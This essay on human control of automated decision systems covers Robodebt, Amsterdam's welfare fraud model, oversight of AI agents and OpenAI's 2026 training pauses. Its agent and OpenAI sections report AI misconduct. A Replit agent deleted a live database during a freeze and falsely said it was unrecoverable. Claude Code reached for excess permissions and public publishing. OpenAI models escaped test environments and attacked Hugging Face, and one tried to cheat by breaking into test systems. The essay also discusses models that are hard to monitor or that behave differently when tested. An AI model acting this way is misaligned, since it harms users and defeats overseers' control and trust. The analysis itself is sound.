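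According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the Royal Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the social security law on calculating income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and had made many people feel like criminals. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It recommended that authorities investigate some individuals for criminal offences but did not publish their names.

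In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. The government also settled a class action, agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds, which is less than A$300 a person. After the commission exposed what officials had known, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

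### A formula that anyone could follow

Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning, and an official could have done the averaging on a calculator. Explaining how the system worked would have added little, because the method was easy to understand and plainly wrong.

Robodebt is still relevant to human control, because control depends on what a system may do and who can stop it. US bank examiners likewise do not judge risk by technical sophistication. An organisation that applies its safeguards only to "AI" could miss a system like Robodebt. The EU's AI Act, for example, is not meant to cover software that merely carries out rules written by people. Canada's directive does cover such software, because it applies to automated decisions.

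### How Amsterdam prepared Smart Check

Dutch officials could also learn from a scandal in their own country. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that built risk profiles. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. The article first appeared in MIT Technology Review, as part of an investigation with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports.

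In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. City officials wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that they would investigate fewer people and find more errors. They predicted it would save €2.4 million a year and hoped it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who are overpaid have to return the money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the real aim as preventing debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

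Data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score.

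*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, lists further safeguards. Staff completed impact assessments on data protection and human rights, and received training and written instructions to counter automation bias. When an application was flagged, one employee would check whether it needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. No one could lose their benefit because of a wrong flag alone, but it could still lead to a stressful investigation and a late payment.

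### Four ways to measure the same bias

The city also had to decide what it meant by fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
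| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag against them was more often wrong, but it treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three measures. Amsterdam chose to use the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations.

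No choice of model could have made all four measures equal. Let *s* be the false positive share and *b* the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation. The false positive rate is then

*s* / (1 − *b*).

In these figures, *b* is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If *s* is the same for both groups and *b* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false accusations. This arithmetic rules out equality on every measure at once, but it doesn't show that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another, as Lighthouse Reports says. In Amsterdam, though, the gap in false discovery rates did grow when the city narrowed the gap it cared about.

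The value of *b* is also uncertain, because it depends on investigators' past decisions, which the city admitted were partly subjective. If investigators were quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, part of the difference between 47% and 60% reflects their prejudice. A wrong flag would then be more likely to count as correct if the applicant was foreign, which would make the model look fairer than it was.

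### Reweighting and the live pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

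The team responded by reweighting the training data so that some examples counted for more than others. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western ones. Among applications that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. This made characteristics associated with a non-Western background less useful to the model for predicting risk. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants widened, which the city had not checked for.

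Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that balancing two large groups doesn't protect the smaller groups within them. A model could treat migrants fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly. Testing every combination of traits would soon leave too few people in each group to measure fairness reliably.

The live pilot ran for a few months between April and August 2023 (published dates differ) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so both biases had reversed. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

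Investigations probably increased because the threshold for flagging applicants suited the training data, in which more than half of the applications deserved investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the same threshold would flag far too many people in ordinary use. The city could have raised it. Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias as convincingly.

The gap between men and women may have been partly due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. A model with equal error rates for both sexes would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. The city would have needed roughly 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

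openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a kinder account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, produced fewer false positives and had an inconclusive bias test. "Inconclusive" is a fair description of the bias. On performance, the Lighthouse account is more convincing because it is much more detailed and rests on figures that the city itself supplied. Data protection law prevented officials from handing over individual records, so, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the journalists sent them tests to run and received the totals. The arrangement was not perfect, since the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

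### The welfare clients' council

Amsterdam consulted the people it planned to screen. Its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council advised the city to stop.

The council objected to the use of characteristics such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory, and to the lack of democratic control over algorithms. It also thought the whole project was disproportionate. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city would process every applicant's personal data to find them.

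The city's developers removed age and some other characteristics from the model but carried on with the project. They had treated the consultation as advice on how to build the model, while the council was giving its view on whether to build it. The council's members stopped taking part after six months. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought they would never have agreed because they feared another scandal. He may be right, but their fear was reasonable after the childcare affair. Their prediction that the model might discriminate was also at least as good as that of Deloitte, the consulting firm that had approved the project.

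Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked. The Participation Council no longer exists because the municipality withdrew the ordinance that established it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

A city that consults people in this way could tell them beforehand which decisions are still open. If it rejects advice to stop, it could publish its reasons and let elected members vote before the pilot begins. The people affected might still disagree, but they would know who had overruled them and why.

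### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. That would probably have brought in enough applications to show whether the gap between men and women was real. The council agreed with the alderman in April 2024.

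Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the city could not exclude unintended discrimination with certainty, a test that no system or caseworker could pass. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, and that one can only really establish it afterwards. A more useful rule for stopping would have set a margin, as the Swedish screening researchers did for interval cancers. Before the pilot, the city could have decided how large a gap between groups it would tolerate, compared with the gap that caseworkers already produced, and how many applications it would need to measure that gap.

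### Did risk management work?

Amsterdam can be seen as a success. The city looked for bias, tested the model first where it could do no harm, ran a short pilot and stopped when the results were poor. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Even if the true cost was several times higher, both the cost and the number of people exposed to the system were tiny compared with Robodebt. On this view, deciding not to adopt a system is a normal result of risk management, and an organisation whose tests never lead to that decision should ask whether they are strict enough.

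The alderman's position also mattered, because he had not built the model, could end it and would have had to defend it in public. He later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had continued with a biased algorithm. The team that had worked on it for years wanted to continue. This is a reason to give the final decision to someone outside the project, and to doubt the US preference for having risk accepted at the lowest appropriate level.

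The opposing view is that Amsterdam should never have tried. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had used every tool that responsible AI recommends and still went ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". He objects to judging people by data on past behaviour, and he added in his formal advice that the city had not shown that the model was necessary or useful enough to justify the risk. IJmker asked whether the money could have paid for staff to have more personal contact with residents. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

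Better pilot results would not have answered every objection. If the model had been accurate and fair, the city could have dismissed the worry about bias, but not the claim that it is wrong to profile every applicant to find the 3% who commit fraud. That claim is about values, and elected politicians could have debated it in 2019 at almost no cost. But without a test, the city could hardly have confirmed the claim that the model would be useless. The model's early results were promising.

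Amsterdam tested its system well, but its decision to start the project was poor. In NIST's framework, an organisation decides whether to proceed before it builds anything, and Amsterdam seems to have made that decision within its welfare department. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned systems, includes a project that was stopped earlier. A New Zealand minister halted a model for predicting risks to children before it was deployed, after seeing concerns raised during an ethics review. The study also describes an algorithm in Idaho that set care budgets for people with disabilities, who got their original budgets back only after a court case.

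### Caseworkers have biases too

When the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, therefore called stopping "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own bias. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

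There are some good reasons to judge a model's bias more strictly than a caseworker's. A model applies the same mistake to every applicant, whereas an applicant who meets a prejudiced caseworker today might meet a fairer one next time. A model's score can also influence the staff who check it, and the experiment with hiring and lending professionals suggests that these staff might not correct its discrimination. But a model is easier to test than a caseworker, and a city can change its threshold in an afternoon. It's inconsistent to reject a model for a bias that staff share unless the model's bias is worse or harder to correct.

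The pilot could not establish whether the model was worse than the old screening. The MIT Technology Review article says that a human reviewed the same applications, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two. According to the city's register, an employee checked each flagged application, and the staff who handled the rest could still pass one on for investigation. Such checks can reveal wrong flags and some missed cases, but not which applications a caseworker would have flagged without the model. The city could have randomly assigned applications to the model or to a caseworker, and had investigators judge the flagged applications without knowing which had flagged them.

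Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said her group had always pointed this out. She saw this as a reason to repair the process rather than automate it. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Groot Wassink conceded in a letter to the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that the city cannot prevent bias entirely because every person has some. He wrote that a second employee checks each decision on an application and that the city would also try adding random checks to those based on suspicion. The random checks are more promising because they would show how common errors are among people whom nobody suspects. But if 3% of cases involve fraud, 1,000 random checks would find only about 30, too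 few to compare groups reliably, and would subject about 970 people who had done nothing wrong to a check.

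## Companies that let AI agents act

In Amsterdam, a case flagged by the model went through three employees before a decision about the person's benefit. When a company gives an AI agent access to its email, files or bank account, the agent may act without any such review, and a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. People can still control such a system, but they have to do more of the work beforehand, by deciding what it is able to do.

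Suppose a wholesaler of garden furniture uses AI to manage its stock. If the system only gives advice, it might recommend ordering 400 parasols, and a buyer who knows the warehouse is full can ignore it. An AI agent would place the order itself, pay the deposit and email customers a delivery date. If it relied on a wrong stock figure, all of those steps would be mistakes. By the time the buyer noticed, the company would owe the supplier money and have to explain the error to its customers.

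The buyer's job also changes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent is usually also its overseer. The buyer wants the parasols ordered before lunch, but she is also supposed to judge each step, foresee its consequences and refuse permission if necessary. She has to fill these roles alone, whereas a radiology department can divide them among several people.

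### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was trying out Replit. The service's AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Lemkin had been blogging about it since 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted his company's live database. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

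Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. SFist (2025) describes his screenshots, which show he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He said the agent then produced false reports, invented user data and told him the database could not be recovered. Yet The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent, which is a good reason not to rely on a system's own account of the damage it has done.

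In the same screenshots, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These replies are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model predicts likely text, and a confession is a likely answer to an angry question whatever the cause.

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit does not seem to dispute the main point. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin, said the deletion "should never be possible" and promised to separate the agent from live systems.

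Lemkin knew enough about the risk to order a freeze and had the authority to do so. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. If Replit had withheld that permission, the data would have been safe even while Lemkin was asleep. But somebody would then have to move finished work into the live system, which would remove some of the convenience Replit was selling.

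### Three near misses at Anthropic

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents from Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. In another, it queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, it failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.

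An automated check blocked all three actions. Anthropic uses these stories to promote that check. Nobody outside the company has confirmed them, and Anthropic does not say how many harmful actions the check missed. The stories are still instructive because in each one the damage would have come from a request that was not reckless. The person who wanted to see some bills would probably have approved a prompt that appeared to offer that, unless they knew what the role allowed.

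### Singapore's framework

The most detailed government guidance on such problems comes from Singapore. Its digital ministry, MDDI, launched the guidance in Davos in January 2026. The ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the guidance, updated it in May after more than 60 companies commented. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) states that people remain accountable for what agents do, but acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every action at scale.

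A company should therefore begin by choosing suitable tasks. IMDA asks how much harm a mistake would do and how likely one is. The harm depends on, among other things, the agent's access to sensitive data, its power to change records as well as read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, the agent's freedom to plan its own steps and its exposure to untrusted material such as web pages. Ordinary software that follows fixed rules does some jobs better. The wholesaler could, for example, let an agent write product descriptions and keep its payroll on the old program.

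The company then limits the agent's tools and data to what the task requires. IMDA wants the system to enforce these limits where possible, because an agent may not follow a written instruction, as Lemkin discovered. A user should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, or a clerk could use one to read the managers' salaries. IMDA also advises against building one all-powerful agent. Agents with narrow permissions get stuck more often, and a busy manager may be tempted to solve this by granting access to everything.

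Each agent should have its own identity in the company's systems, with a record of who is responsible for it. If the stock agent logs in with the buyer's password, its orders will be recorded as hers. A central list of agents also lets the company find the ones that nobody uses any more and remove their access. IMDA would accept a department, or even a supervising agent, as the responsible party, but a named person is safer, for the same reason that US agencies need a signature when they accept a risk.

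People should approve actions that are consequential, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The request should be short and make the risk clear, and for the riskiest actions the company can require the approver to write down a reason. If no approver is available, the agent should not act. IMDA also wants companies to audit the approvers by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how long they take. Approvers who rarely refuse or who answer very quickly may have stopped reading the requests.

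A company can introduce an agent in stages, starting with trained users, a few tools and low-risk systems. Once the agent is in use, the company records its actions and decides in advance which alerts can wait for a scheduled review and which should halt the agent until someone has investigated. Staff need training in how agents commonly fail and enough practice at the underlying work to do it themselves when the agent is unavailable, a need Bainbridge identified in industrial plants. IMDA is especially concerned about junior staff, because agents are taking over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn.

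This is sensible advice, but it contains almost no thresholds. A company won't learn from it how large a payment should require approval, or how quick an answer is too quick. The framework also offers case studies instead of measurements, and the organisations in them had a say in how their work was described.

### Dayos, GovTech and Tencent

Dayos, a company that sells AI automation to other businesses, put an AI agent in charge of its internal IT requests. The company first rated each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

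| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the accounts structure | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to the live system | Nothing |

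Dayos reports that the agent replaced its old ticketing software within 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It does not report how often the agent makes mistakes.

Putting access requests in the lowest tier looks like an error. Dayos classes these requests as fully reversible, and an engineer can withdraw access in seconds, but a person who has already copied the files still has them. The check before the action is also weak, because the employee who asked for access also confirms the agent's proposal and has little reason to complain about getting too much.

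GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, introduced coding agents in stages. From October 2025 only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile the agency set up central records of what the agents did and a list of approved connections. It is now giving developers in other agencies access, with contractors to follow.

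During the first stage, GovTech found that the agents asked for approval too often, so it let users run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can carry out some commands without asking. This seems better than telling people to pay closer attention, because a mistake inside the sandbox does little damage. The case study doesn't report the number of incidents, so it is unclear whether GovTech's caution prevented any or was unnecessary.

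The coding agent from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, asks for permission depending on the type of action. It reads files freely but needs approval to change them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval to run a command can last for a whole project, although some commands can delete far more than an edit can. Tencent partly reduces this risk by monitoring for suspicious commands and asking for approval again when it finds one. The agent also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps users who can't read the code understand what they are approving.

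### Choosing which 5% of actions to review

Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a proper review of each takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, enough to occupy 12 to 13 full-time staff, and the company might as well do the work without the agent. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% would take five hours a day.

To find that 5%, the company could score each action from 0 to 2 on how much money is involved, how hard the action is to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. It could then review every action with a total score of 3 or more.

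| Action | Amount | Hard to reverse | Sensitive data | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewrite a product description | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund £80 to a customer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change the bank account on file for a supplier | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Permanently delete old customer records | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Email customers' bank details to an outside accountant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pay a supplier £9,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

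The change of bank account is the dangerous action in this table. A fraudster could write to the wholesaler in a supplier's name and give a new account number. The agent would update the record without review, because anyone could reverse the change in a minute. The next day the agent would prepare the £9,000 payment, and a reviewer would approve it after seeing a familiar supplier and the expected amount. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, and the same reasoning applies here. The company should score an action by what will follow from it, which would give the change of account 2 points for reversibility and send it to a reviewer.

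Small amounts can also add up. If the agent mistakenly pays 30 refunds of £150 to the same person, the company loses £4,500 without anyone reviewing the payments. A daily limit per customer would prevent this without taking up staff time.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the selection matters. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 actions would do real harm, and reviewers stop three-quarters of the harmful actions they see.

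| What people review | Hours a day | Harmful actions they see | Harmful actions they stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| 5%, well chosen | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| 5%, no better than a random choice | 5 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

If the company selects well what to review, it gets most of the benefit of full review in a twentieth of the time. Otherwise, it spends five hours a day on review for almost no benefit, and even perfect reviewers would hardly help because they would still see only one of the 20.

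The company can't tell from the reviewed actions alone which of these situations it is in. To find out, it could spend another hour a day checking 20 actions drawn at random from the other 1,900. Over a month of 20 working days, a careful check would find about one harmful action if the selection is good and about four if it is no better than chance. Because these numbers are small, the company might need several months of sampling to be confident.

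Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review every one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate the wholesaler would have 16 a day, which would take 48 minutes to review. But nearly half of those tool calls were for software engineering, where earlier versions of a file are usually easy to restore. In a business that uses agents to pay suppliers and write to customers, a larger share of their actions will probably be irreversible.

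### Oversight that wears down the overseer

These calculations assume that reviewers stay alert. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society argue that reviewers won't, because "oversight degrades the overseer".

Human oversight weakens even within a working day. An agent produces plans, reasons and results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission. Most requests are harmless, so users develop approval fatigue and stop checking closely what they approve. When a rare dangerous request arrives, they have to switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful thought in the middle of a task, which people don't do easily.

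Deskilling builds up over months, and beginners may never acquire the knowledge they need to recognise a bad result. In the worst case, the agent's developer uses approvals as a sign of success in training. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce more of them, which makes careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes for both developers and employers. Developers could have users record their own decision before they see the agent's, or let the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding sheer output and make sure that whoever approves an action does not benefit from it. At Dayos, for instance, someone other than the employee who wants access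 would confirm the request.

They also propose planting known errors among the agent's actions, much like the test suggested earlier for the sandwich chain's recruiters. If a reviewer missed one, the employer could respond with a break or retraining. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. Staff may also change how they work to score well on the measure. If the wholesaler praised reviewers for rejecting more actions, they would reject more, including many good orders.

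Some object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a plan. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but reply that a tired person won't read them carefully and that no interface can fix a badly organised working day.

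Their argument appears in a position paper that reports no experiment of its own. Much of the evidence comes from older forms of automation, people using chatbots, and programmers describing their own boredom. The colonoscopy evidence in the section on Sweden also fits the claim about fading skills, but the AI in that case prompted doctors and never acted by itself. The claims about fatigue are easier to test because the companies that sell agents record what users approve.

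### What users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's records from late 2025 and early 2026 show that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

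Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. In the first section's terms, they have moved from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases and because the agent was slow or doing too much in 17%. Stopping an agent because it is slow is not a check for dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning, so the figures don't establish that individuals changed.

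For other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where a mistake is probably harder to spot. The true figures may be lower, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic published stronger evidence of approval fatigue in August 2026. It reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but attentive users would do the same if nearly all requests were safe. So the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, at some point in each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50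 or more requests.

If the wholesaler's reviewers did as badly, they would stop about two of the 16 harmful actions in the well-chosen 5%, instead of 12. That estimate is too pessimistic, because spending three minutes on a payment is a much more serious check than clicking in the middle of a programming task, and the testers were working on somebody else's project with nothing to lose. Those who had reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. But even the early figure is so low that fatigue can't be the main problem, and most people were not reading the requests properly from the start.

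Anthropic stands to benefit from this result, since agents that stop less often get more work done. It published the experiment to explain why an automated check would replace manual approval as the default for many customers, and it reports that the check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Independent researchers should repeat the comparison before other companies rely on it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

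People's attention may be better spent on reviewing plans than on approving single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they at least show that people read the plans and have opinions about them. The buyer at the wholesaler can judge whether the company needs 400 parasols much better than she can judge the 30 steps it takes to order them. However, the agent may do something that was not in the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. A company that relies on plans therefore still needs firm limits on the agent's permissions.

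The evidence supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim about approval fatigue, at least for long series of small requests, but it doesn't address their claim that months of overseeing agents erode people's skills. Anthropic found that its staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have become less attentive, or the agent may have needed less help, and the number of interventions doesn't show which. The same ambiguity weakens IMDA's advice to watch for a low rate of refusals.

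To find out whether staff miss errors because they tire or because the review itself doesn't work, the wholesaler could add two harmless fake errors to the 100 actions they review each day. This would take six more minutes a day. After a month the company would have 40 results, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 15 percentage points. If staff catch most errors in the morning and few in the afternoon, the company could divide the five hours of review among several people. If they catch few at any time of day, it should stop the agent from making large payments until it has found a review that works.

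## OpenAI's halted training and release in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, repeatedly had to decide whether to keep training its models and whether to release them. A developer makes these decisions well before a business using the model can apply its own controls, such as cutting off an agent's access to a bank account. OpenAI paused training twice, delayed its largest planned training run and cancelled the release of a new model, mostly under its own rules, which it was rewriting at the time. The pauses followed incidents in which its models got out of restricted test and training environments, in one case attacking the AI company Hugging Face.

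### Capability thresholds

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on the most serious risks of its models. It sets capability thresholds, which describe in advance what a dangerous model could do. When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must have matching safeguards in place. In February 2026, OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below "Critical".

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. At this level, OpenAI needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, to stop criminals from misusing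 the model and to contain it if it acts without authorisation.

Safeguards are necessary during development because the July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. OpenAI believes the protections in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but a rule that applied only to release would not have required them during the test.

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, relying mainly on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters are supposed to catch the rest. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

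That is a large improvement, but a model that makes no attempt in 100 independent tests could still have a true rate of about 3%, which is high for a model that carries out thousands of tasks. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in real use.

People may also find it harder to see what Astra is planning. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra seems to do less of its thinking in this text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. So although OpenAI had better evidence of how Astra behaved in tests, it was less able to notice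 if the model behaved worse elsewhere.

Most of the people who weigh this evidence work for OpenAI. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the advisory group "may" review the company's decisions and that the committee may oversee them. That wording doesn't specify which decisions must go to either body.

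The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticises how OpenAI has restructured, argues that safety is the one narrow area where the non-profit kept full control. It points out that employees nevertheless made many of the decisions around the July incident, including how to supervise the models and how soon to resume work. It calls for the non-profit to be accountable for those decisions.

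### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's decisions affected different models and kinds of work, but most concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls |
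| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI restarted it under new safety requirements |
| From 3 September | Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities | A small group of testers got access first |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI resumed training without live internet access |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled it |

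Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring. It kept the largest run on hold longer because it wanted more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they act as people intend. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

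On the day it announced the pause, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company should revise its rules after they fail to prevent an attack. But OpenAI was also about to decide whether Astra met those rules, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a new requirement was stricter or just easier for Astra to meet.

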